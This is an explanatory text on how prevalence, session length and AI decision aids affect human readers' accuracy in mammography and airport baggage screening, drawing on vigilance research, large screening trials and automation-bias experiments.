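Software can also change the prevalence a reader faces by sorting women before anyone reads their mammograms, as it did in a recent Swedish trial. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software puts 85% of those 80 in a high-risk group of 1,000. Prevalence is then 6.8% in the high-risk group (68 of 1,000) and about 0.13% in the low-risk group (12 of 9,000). In batches of 40, a reader would see an average of nearly three cancers per high-risk batch, but only one in about every 19 low-risk batches.

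The model predicts a looser criterion and longer searches on the high-risk list, and a stricter criterion and shorter searches on the low-risk list. We can estimate how far the criterion should move for a reader who wants to recall women above some fixed chance of cancer. Before sorting, there is one woman with cancer for every 124 without. On the high-risk list the ratio is one to about 14, so evidence one ninth as strong is enough for recall. On the low-risk list it is one to 749, so the evidence has to be six times as strong. With the normal curves introduced earlier,

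change in c = ln(old odds ÷ new odds) ÷ d′

where the odds are the number of women with cancer divided by the number without. For the reader in the earlier worked example, whose d′ is 2.82, the criterion goes from 0.23 to −0.55 on the high-risk list and to 0.87 on the low-risk list.

| | High-risk list | Low-risk list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criterion: sensitivity | 88% | 88% | 88% |
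| Same criterion: cancers found | 60 | 11 | 70 |
| Same criterion: healthy women recalled | 47 | 449 | 496 |
| Adjusted criterion: sensitivity | 97% | 70% | 93% |
| Adjusted criterion: cancers found | 66 | 8 | 75 |
| Adjusted criterion: healthy women recalled | 181 | 101 | 282 |

(The numbers of cancers do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

With the adjustment, the reader finds about four more cancers overall and avoids more than 200 false recalls, so becoming stricter when cancer is rare can be sensible. But women with cancer on the software's low-risk list are worse off, because the reader misses three or four of their 12 cancers, compared with one or two under the original criterion.

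The real harm to them would probably be greater. The calculation assumes the reader has the same d′ on both lists, but cancers that the software rates as low risk are likely to be faint and hard for readers to detect too. The calculation also leaves out the quitting threshold. A shorter search is most harmful when a cancer does not attract attention at first glance.

The evidence that readers would behave this way is only indirect. Players of the airport game found 27% of the items that appeared below a certain rate, and a prevalence of 0.13% is close to that rate. It is also close to the chance of cancer calculated earlier for a woman with a blank mammogram. A "low risk" label might have the same effect as the "Cancer Absent" message in Patterson and Kunar's experiments, where people missed more cancers when every image carried a verdict.

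However, readers may not keep the two lists separate. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches. Target prevalence was 10, 50 or 90% in one search and always 50% in the other. Prevalence in the first search affected performance in the second only when the items in the two searches looked alike. Mammograms on the two lists look alike, so a reader who switches between them might use much the same criterion for both. If so, the predicted difference would be larger when the lists are read in separate sessions.

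### What a cancer-rich test can measure

A test set rich in cancers tends to overstate the share of cancers a reader catches in routine screening. Suppose a hospital's readers find 88% of the cancers in such a test. If the full gap that Evans and colleagues found applied to them, they would find 70% in routine screening and miss 24 of every 80 cancers there, instead of about 10. The test would also overstate how often they recall healthy women.

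Testing readers with and without CAD on the same set does not fully solve the problem. If missing marks do more harm when cancers are rare, as Drew and colleagues' results suggest, the loss of seven percentage points on unmarked cancers in Taplin's test may understate the loss in ordinary practice. Measures of discriminability such as d′ and the area under the curve should carry over better to ordinary practice, because prevalence has little effect on them in the laboratory. They are useful for comparing two displays or two groups of readers, but a hospital cannot work out from them how many cancers its readers will miss.

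The same problem arises outside medicine when people check computer output that is wrong a third of the time in an experiment, then use a system that is wrong once in 100 cases. Planting known errors in ordinary work gives a more realistic estimate but is slow. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to plant 50 cancer cases without making cancer noticeably more common among the cases being reviewed.

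## Accuracy over a reading session

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Many organisations also assume that people miss more as a session goes on, so they limit continuous work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite rules that give readers of cervical smears a break every 10 to 15 minutes and airport baggage screeners one every 20 to 30 minutes. Most of the evidence for a decline comes from laboratory studies. In breast screening, researchers have since followed hundreds of readers through ordinary sessions and found a different pattern.

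### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a pointer for two hours and report its double steps. They detected fewer after about half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time. In a 1944 Royal Air Force report, radar operators on duty got worse after 30 minutes when looking for submarines and after 45 minutes when looking for aircraft, but the report was brief and did not give the number of operators.

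According to *The vigilance decrement*, a half-hour rest or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's observers, and so did feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

There are two main kinds of explanation. Overload theories hold that sustained attention is hard work and drains a limited supply of mental resources. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls this the predominant account and associates it with Warm and colleagues, among others. Underload theories hold that the task is so monotonous that people's attention drifts elsewhere. Early versions attributed the decline to falling arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention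 system performance* points out that people consistently find vigilance tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, which falling arousal cannot explain.

The two accounts predict opposite effects of workload: accuracy should fall faster under a heavy workload if people run out of resources, and under a light one if they get bored. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a routine response whenever a rare signal appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of trials when the demands were high, and stayed at about 65% when they were low. This result favours the resource account, but Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that performance on this kind of task also depends on the ability to suppress a habitual response.

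The effect of the telephone call is harder to explain by overload. A short interruption gives depleted mental resources little time to recover, but it could easily relieve boredom.

### Lower discriminability or a stricter criterion

In the 1960s, two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to the decline and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked whether it was brighter than usual and how sure they were. They found no fall in discriminability (d′) during the session and concluded that people had become more reluctant to report doubtful signals. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that occasionally paused, and found that d′ did fall, even when people had to choose between alternatives and the criterion (c) could not affect the result.

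One proposed resolution is that d′ falls when events come quickly and the criterion shifts when they come slowly. These two sets of experiments do not fit it well, because Broadbent and Gregory's flashes came slightly more often than once every five seconds, the rate at which people responded in Mackworth and Taylor's task.

Skinner and Giesbrecht identify the rarity of false alarms as a problem in most vigilance tasks. Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the hit rate then drops to 80%. The false-alarm rate will fall to about 0.02% if only the criterion has become stricter, but it may stay at 0.1% if the observer has lost discriminability instead. A session with 500 non-targets would average 0.1 false alarms in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Most sessions of either kind would contain none, so the two cases would usually look the same.

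People may also stop watching for a while, as Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963. Suppose someone who normally detects 80% of targets, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, looks away for a fifth of the time. The two rates fall to 64% and 4%. The calculated d′ drops from 2.49 to 2.11 and c rises from 0.40 to 0.70, although the person still judges signals just as well when looking.

Screening is better suited in one respect to separating d′ from the criterion, because readers recall several healthy women in every hundred. With enough readings, researchers can therefore measure even a small change in the false-alarm rate.

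### Reversing the second reader's order

Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found the first sign that readers' decisions change over a session in English breast screening. Their small study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, used records of four years of decisions by seven readers at one centre. The readers recalled more women in the first 10 cases after a break of over an hour than in the next 10. There were too few cancers to tell whether they also detected more cancers in the first 10.

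The large English trial introduced earlier, CO-OPS, followed from this work. When both readers go through a batch in the same order, any decline in accuracy affects both on the same women. If the second reader starts from the other end, they are still fresh for the women the first reader sees last. When the fresh reader spots a cancer that the tired one has missed, the two disagree, and arbitration can still lead to a recall. If accuracy does decline over a batch, reversing the second reader's order should produce more disagreements and detect more cancers.

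Software assigned each batch at random just before a reader opened it. Readers knew which direction they were reading in, but could not tell the batch's group from this, because both readers worked backwards on some control batches. The trial included 1,194,147 women.

| | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
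| Disagreements between readers | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had estimated from older records that readers might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, if the order was reversed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit that large is unlikely. The result was the same at the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader.

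The batches may have been too short for a decline to develop. Half covered 35 women or fewer, and even a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read. In the laboratory, the decline is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes. Readers also departed from the plan for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would have diluted any effect.

First readers recalled fewer women as a batch went on, from 6.4% of those in first position to 4.6% of those in 40th position, but their odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at both positions (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05).

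### Two hundred women without a break

Many readers go straight from one batch to the next, so the trial's records also contain much longer sessions. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used these records to follow 360 readers through up to 200 women's cases in a row. They treated 20 minutes without a decision as a break, and counted only first readers' decisions because second readers at most centres could see the first reader's decision.

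| Women read since the last break | Recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Sensitivity did not change significantly, while specificity rose. Nearly half of the fall in recall came in the first 40 cases. At the median speed of 36 seconds per case, 200 cases take two hours, so these readers worked well past the half hour after which Mackworth's observers declined.

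Breaks partly reversed the change. At the start of a session, readers recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the researchers also counted sessions that followed shorter breaks. Requiring frequent breaks could therefore increase false recalls.

The fall in recall might be due to differences between the women early and late in a batch rather than a change in the readers. Readers recalled 7.8% of women who had not attended before and 3.2% of those who had, so recall would fall along the list if new attenders tended to come near the start.

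Comparing forward and reversed batches can test whether recall falls because the reader changes or because the women in each half of the list differ. If readers always recalled 5% of the women in the first half of a list and 4% of those in the second, recall would fall during a forward reading and rise during a backward one. If the reader changes, recall should fall in both directions. Recall and time per woman both fell in both directions, in 534,108 forward readings and 524,908 backward ones. The published comparison stops at position 60, so it is a weaker check on the later part of a long session.

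Reversing the order cannot remove differences between readers. People who read quickly and recall few women might also prefer long sessions, and would then supply most of the data at late positions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, so that the same sessions supplied both early and late cases, and the pattern remained. However, readers could stop when they felt tired, so the results apply to sessions that people chose to continue. The results might be different if everyone had to read 200 cases.

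The evidence that cancer detection stays stable is also less precise than the evidence that recall falls. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, or 40 such steps, that compounds to about 0.92. The best estimate is therefore an 8% fall in the odds of detection over the session, with an interval that runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

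The sensitivity figures include interval cancers, which here means cancers that doctors diagnosed within three years of a negative screen. The records of these cancers are probably incomplete, since they contain 1.9 per 1,000 women, compared with the 2.9 per 1,000 usually reported for the United Kingdom. This would distort the trend only if the missing cancers were concentrated at particular positions in the reading session.

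### Three million Norwegian readings

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found that sensitivity fell over a batch. They analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme, and counted a batch as over after 15 minutes without a decision. The sensitivity and specificity below come from their statistical model, which adjusts for time of day and day of the week. The last two columns apply the formulas given earlier to these figures.

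| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Between positions 10 and 150, d′ hardly changes and the criterion becomes stricter. If d′ had stayed at 2.83, the stricter criterion alone would have lowered sensitivity to 86.1%, close to the 85.9% in the table. The radiologists seem to have stayed about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue but become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious.

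In 10,000 readings, about 48 of them from women with cancer, radiologists would miss one or two more cancers at position 150 than at position 10 and raise about 110 fewer false alarms. The other radiologist on the case might still catch the missed cancers. A false alarm here is a suspicious score from one radiologist, which sends the case to a discussion and only sometimes leads to a recall.

Radiologists' median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading explains only 17% of the fall in correctly identified cancers.

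The stable d′ depends on how the study counted misses. The count excluded interval cancers. A radiologist's negative score counted as a miss only if the other radiologist flagged the woman and further tests found cancer, so a cancer that both radiologists overlooked did not count as a miss. This makes sensitivity look too high throughout a batch. If both radiologists overlook more cancers late in the batch, it also hides part of the decline.

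Cancers were also unusually common at the start of batches. Radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 3.8 per 1,000 after position 66. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader sometimes pointed out a suspicious case, which the radiologist then read early. If those cancers were easier to see, the harder ones would come later, and sensitivity would fall even if the radiologists read just as carefully. The researchers left the first three positions out of the model for this reason.

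In the model's results, flagged and missed cancers add up to about 4.6 per 1,000 readings at position 10 but only 4.4 at position 150. The missing cancers may have been moved forward in the queue, or both radiologists may have missed them. In the worst case, with 4.6 cancers per 1,000 at both positions, sensitivity at position 150 would be about 80% and d′ about 2.6. A criterion shift is the most likely main explanation, but the data do not rule out some loss of discriminability.

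### How far England and Norway disagree

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter about recalling women, but that this led to fewer additional missed cancers in England. If English readers begin a session by recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer, the women they stop recalling when they become slightly stricter will mostly be healthy. They cite the programmes' different detection rates, which their article misprints as 42 and 88 per thousand instead of 4.2 and 8.8. As they acknowledge, the two countries also differ in the women's risk and in the time between screens, so this comparison only weakly supports the explanation.

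The Norwegian and English results may not conflict much. In the Norwegian model, radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at position 10 and 3.6 at position 200, a fall of 10%. The best English estimate is a fall of about 8% over 200 cases. The English confidence interval just includes no change, but the Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings, so it could detect a smaller effect.

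The rise in specificity in the English study also makes a small loss of sensitivity plausible. In sessions that began after a break of at least eight hours, specificity rose from 95.3% over the first 30 cases to 96.5% after the 90th. If d′ stayed constant, a reader who found 80% of cancers early in such a session would find about 76% later. This assumes the equal-spread normal curves introduced earlier, and curves of a different shape could give a smaller loss. Both studies fit the Multiple-Decision Model, in which readers can become stricter and stop searching sooner without any change in d′.

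### Time of day and newer readers

Time of day differs from time on task, since a radiologist may start a new session at four in the afternoon. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a 2022 study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and Ana Lourenco, based on more than 40,000 breast tomosynthesis examinations and 57,000 standard digital mammograms in Rhode Island. Tomosynthesis produces hundreds of thin image slices of the breast, while a standard mammogram has four views.

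Among radiologists with five years of experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman after tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day. At that pace, a radiologist who started at the overall recall rate of 9% would reach about 13% after four hours. The researchers found no such rise among more experienced radiologists with either kind of image.

Lourenco attributes the rise to fatigue and suggests that experienced radiologists rely more on quick, automatic judgement. But the radiologists in that study became more willing to recall women over the day, whereas readers in England and Norway became less willing during a session. Backmann and colleagues also cite their earlier study of Norwegian radiologists, whose sensitivity fell and specificity rose over the day. Fatigue therefore does not seem to push all readers in the same direction. The women who attend at different hours may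 also differ.

In CO-OPS, pairs of readers detected cancer in 0.85% of women, whether both read the batch as their first of the day or both read it later. Two readers can compensate for each other's lapses, so this does not rule out a decline in one of them.

### Batch size for other images

How long a reader can safely work in one session may depend on how demanding each case is. Jones, Marshall and colleagues trained 43 mammogram readers to interpret a shortened form of breast MRI (*Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, 2024). Each reader judged 125 scans in as many sittings as they liked, and learned the right answer after each one.

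Accuracy tended to fall after the first 50 scans in a batch, which would take about an hour to read at the median reading times. Specificity changed significantly over a batch, and sensitivity tended to fall, though not significantly. The 15 readers who read all 125 scans in one sitting showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the decline wasn't only due to less careful readers choosing longer batches.

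The figure of 50 is hard to apply to screening. About 44% of the women in the test had cancer, many of the readers were new to MRI, and the readers were still learning from constant feedback. Learning should have made them more accurate late in a batch, so the decline is more striking than it would be in an ordinary test. But the best batch size could be quite different for readers who already know the task well.

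Backmann and colleagues suggest reading mammograms in batches of about 60 to 70. They based this partly on another study, in which radiologists began to blink more after about 23 minutes, and estimated how many mammograms a reader covers in that time. In their own data, sensitivity falls gradually as specificity rises, with no sudden drop around position 60. A screening programme could reasonably choose a longer or shorter batch depending on how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

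### Airport screeners

Researchers can measure detection during real baggage screening because software can insert images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, used such images to test the European limit of 20 minutes on continuous screening. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes.

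| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Inserted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But the average "60-minute" session lasted only 35 minutes, partly because screeners could stop when they felt tired. Most survey respondents found it hard to continue after about 30 to 40 minutes.

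Within the long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. Boredom would produce the opposite pattern. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for searching, which a simple loss of mental resources does not explain. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people change how they search to save effort, spending less time on each image and so reporting fewer targets.

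A much larger study suggests that detection does decline slightly even in short sessions. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 images with inserted threats that 1,482 screeners judged in sessions of up to 25 minutes. For each additional standard deviation of time spent screening, the odds of detecting a threat fell by 2.6%, which would lower a detection rate of 87% by about 0.3 percentage points. The decline was steeper when screeners had more images per minute, and it was no gentler in a quiet room than at a noisy checkpoint.

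The two studies differ in statistical significance mostly because they differ in size. Buser and colleagues estimated that the odds fell by 6.6% for each standard deviation of time, but they had only 6,332 inserted threats in the long sessions, and their interval included no change. (A standard deviation also covers more minutes when sessions are longer.) Latscha and colleagues found that screeners spent less and less time on the threats they missed, while the time they spent on those they detected hardly changed. This would be expected if people give up on an image sooner as a session goes on.

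Neither study could separate d′ from the criterion, because the airports did not record which of the other bags contained prohibited items. In both studies, differences between screeners were much larger than the effect of time, so choosing and training screeners well may matter more than the exact session length.

### Cases in a year

The number of cases a reader judges in a year doesn't determine how many they judge in one session. Readers in England have to read at least 5,000 cases a year, which they could do in 25 sessions of 200 or 125 sessions of 40. Yearly volume could change readers' skill because it affects how much practice they get and how many cancers they see, while a long session mainly affects how they use the skill they have.

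The European Commission's breast cancer initiative suggests that each reader assess between 3,500 and 11,000 examinations a year. The session studies don't test that range, because they compare early cases with late ones, not busy readers with less busy ones. Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret, because readers with high yearly totals may also work longer sessions, and centres may give more work to readers who are already good. Similarly, people who review code over many months may improve their judgement with practice, while a long afternoon of reviewing makes them less careful.

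### Why the laboratory differs from the clinic

The double step of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment, so an observer who was not paying attention missed it for good. But a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose mind wanders for 10 seconds can look again. The lapse may slow the reading without causing a missed cancer. The airport results also suggest that pace matters, since detection declined most when images came quickly.

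Readers in screening can also choose when to rest. In the laboratory, breaks often reduce the decline, but it is less clear that people need to choose when to take them. Buser and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices detected threats as well with fixed breaks as with breaks they took whenever they wanted.

Expertise and real stakes may also help. The English readers judge thousands of mammograms a year and know that a miss could harm a patient, whereas volunteers in an experiment know that nobody is at risk. But the wartime radar operators also had strong reasons to find submarines, and their performance still declined after half an hour. Unlike mammogram readers, they could not hold the picture still. This makes control over the pace the most convincing explanation, though the radar evidence is thin. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a later study in which 16 operators showed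 no decline when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic data.

These conditions all occur together in a screening clinic, so researchers cannot tell from the reader data how much each contributes. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement results entirely from the conditions researchers create to measure it. The declines among Norwegian radiologists and airport screeners suggest that his claim is too strong, but they are far too small to justify applying Mackworth's 30-minute limit to mammography.

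### Sessions with an aid

The mammogram readers in these session studies worked without software that marked or judged the images, so their results do not show how people who review algorithmic output perform over a session.

An aid could make the changes over a session smaller or larger. Readers who grow stricter might dismiss more of its prompts, including correct ones, or they might save effort by letting the aid do more of the searching. Buser and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on automation when they had more work to do. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* reports that drivers whose vigilance declines while using automation are likely to stop monitoring and turn to other activities. Such a lapse would look much like complacency, even if the driver's trust in the automation had not changed.

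Suppose a study tested readers with and without an aid, both early and late in a session, and they detected the following shares of the cancers that the software left unmarked:

| | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 50% | 47% |
| With the aid | 43% | 34% |

In this invented example, the aid lowers detection by seven percentage points at the start of the session, and detection without the aid falls by three points over time. If the two effects added up, readers with the aid would detect 40% late in the session. They detect only 34%, because their growing reliance on the aid lowers detection by a further six points. Researchers who tested only aided readers would see a drop from 43% to 34% and might attribute all of it to time.

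Such a study would have to be very large in ordinary screening. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer and the software leaves a fifth of the cancers unmarked, researchers would need to screen 625,000 women to obtain 1,000 unmarked cancers, and those cancers would then be divided among the four groups.

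## Screening with deep-learning systems

Readers dismissed most of the older software's marks because so many were false. Newer systems use deep learning, in which a program learns from many labelled images to recognise patterns that indicate cancer. They can give the whole examination a risk score as well as mark places on it. In retrospective studies, they have been about as accurate as breast radiologists. Readers therefore have better reason to follow these systems, but they also have fewer opportunities to see them make mistakes.

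### Wrong suggestions in a mammography test

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

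The table shows the share of mammograms that each group categorized correctly. The last column is the average over the 40 mammograms, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions.

| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

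Experience made little difference to the radiologists' accuracy unless the suggestion was wrong, when the difference was large. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. The very experienced group had only five members, but its drop in accuracy was still statistically significant.

These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions but include no unaided readings, so they do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. If they would have been right 50% of the time, both effects were about 30 points. Assuming the mammograms with right suggestions were as difficult as those with wrong ones, the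 suggestions raised this group's overall accuracy if its unaided accuracy was below 62%.

A graph in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that readers sped up during the experiment. However, time on task probably does not explain the gap, because the mammograms came in random order. A wrong category also does not always change the woman's follow-up, since "negative" and "benign" mammograms both lead to routine screening.

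### Correct judgements that wrong advice overturned

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in each image first without help and then with an AI system, which provides a baseline that the mammography test lacks. The AI was a working program, so its errors were realistic. It was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

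The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. They recorded automation bias when an expert's first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, the rate of about 7% given earlier. In 29 others, correct advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a wrong estimate.

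The 7% rate understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong. Its denominator includes cases in which this could not happen, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

By this count, advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet the mean error of the experts' estimates fell when they had the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with a 10-second countdown on each image. Estimates can become more accurate on average even if a few near the threshold move to the wrong side of it.

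Overturned judgements had a larger mean error with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points). But each condition had only 19 overturned judgements, and their errors varied so much that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues separately measured anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have seen, whether or not that number is right. In their statistical model of the expert's second estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

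Suppose an expert first estimates 60% and the AI gives 40%. With these weights, the expert's second estimate is about 51%. This is nine points lower, but both estimates are above 25%, so the case cannot count as automation bias. If the expert first estimates 30% and the AI gives 10%, the second estimate is about 21%, also nine points lower. When the true figure is above 25%, that shift counts as an overturned judgement. Anchoring can therefore be just as strong in cases that the first measure does not count.

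Moving towards the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. The weight of 0.44 may also exaggerate the AI's influence. The AI and the expert both estimate the same true value, so the expert's second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's even if the expert never saw it. A second unaided session would have shown how large this resemblance is.

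### A Swedish trial of risk scores

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The trial, known as MASAI, used the AI system Transpara (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers first judged the images without the marks. The software flagged the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and readers were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

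The cancers found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how sharply the score separated them.

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this a "beneficial bias". Research on rare targets predicts the same shift in criterion after cases are sorted by risk.

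Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
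| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so with 44% fewer readings. (The saving in total work is smaller. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that reading screening mammograms takes up about 9% of radiologists' time at Norwegian breast centres.)

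The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than the fall in interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points therefore depend on counting the extra detected cancers as cancers that ordinary screening misses. Some of them might never have caused harm, and others might safely have been found at the next round. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and there were no extra low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Results from later screening rounds would give better evidence of how many of the extra cancers needed to be found early.

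Specificity was the same in both groups, so the extra detections did not come simply from recalling more healthy women. The older CAD software often increased such recalls.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias, because false positives had not increased. The lack of an increase is good evidence against frequent commission errors but not against omission errors, because a radiologist who clears a woman with cancer because the AI gave her a score of 3 does not create a false positive.

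The trial cannot measure such errors directly because the researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms. They know how many cancers the AI had scored low were found by radiologists who could see the score, but not how many a pair of radiologists would have found without it. They plan to store the mammograms for later reanalysis, which could fill this gap.

### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

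*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The study computed AI results for every woman. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, for each examination, whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

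The software tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" and treated about 1.5% as highly suspicious. The reader first judged each suspicious examination without help. If the reader saw nothing wrong, an alert that Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net showed the suspected location, and the reader could accept or reject it.

Radiologists chose which examinations to read in the AI viewer. Some used it for those tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some features that help with difficult cases. This left more women with cancer in the control group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis and give more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

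| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted increase in detection is 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%), more than twice the unadjusted increase of about 8%. Recall rose clearly before adjustment but fell slightly after it. The adjustment is sensible, and the result held in many checks, but a conclusion that depends this much on a statistical model is weaker than one from a randomised trial.

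Readers saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077. Doctors then diagnosed cancer in 204 of those 1,077 women. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. Some probably would have, but each woman had a second reader who might have noticed the cancer. A radiologist who knows that an alert will follow a miss may also search less carefully the first time. If so, some of the cancers caught by the alert are ones the radiologist would have found if there had been no alert system.

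The women whom the AI tagged as normal provide a rare look at possible omission errors in routine work.

| Women tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

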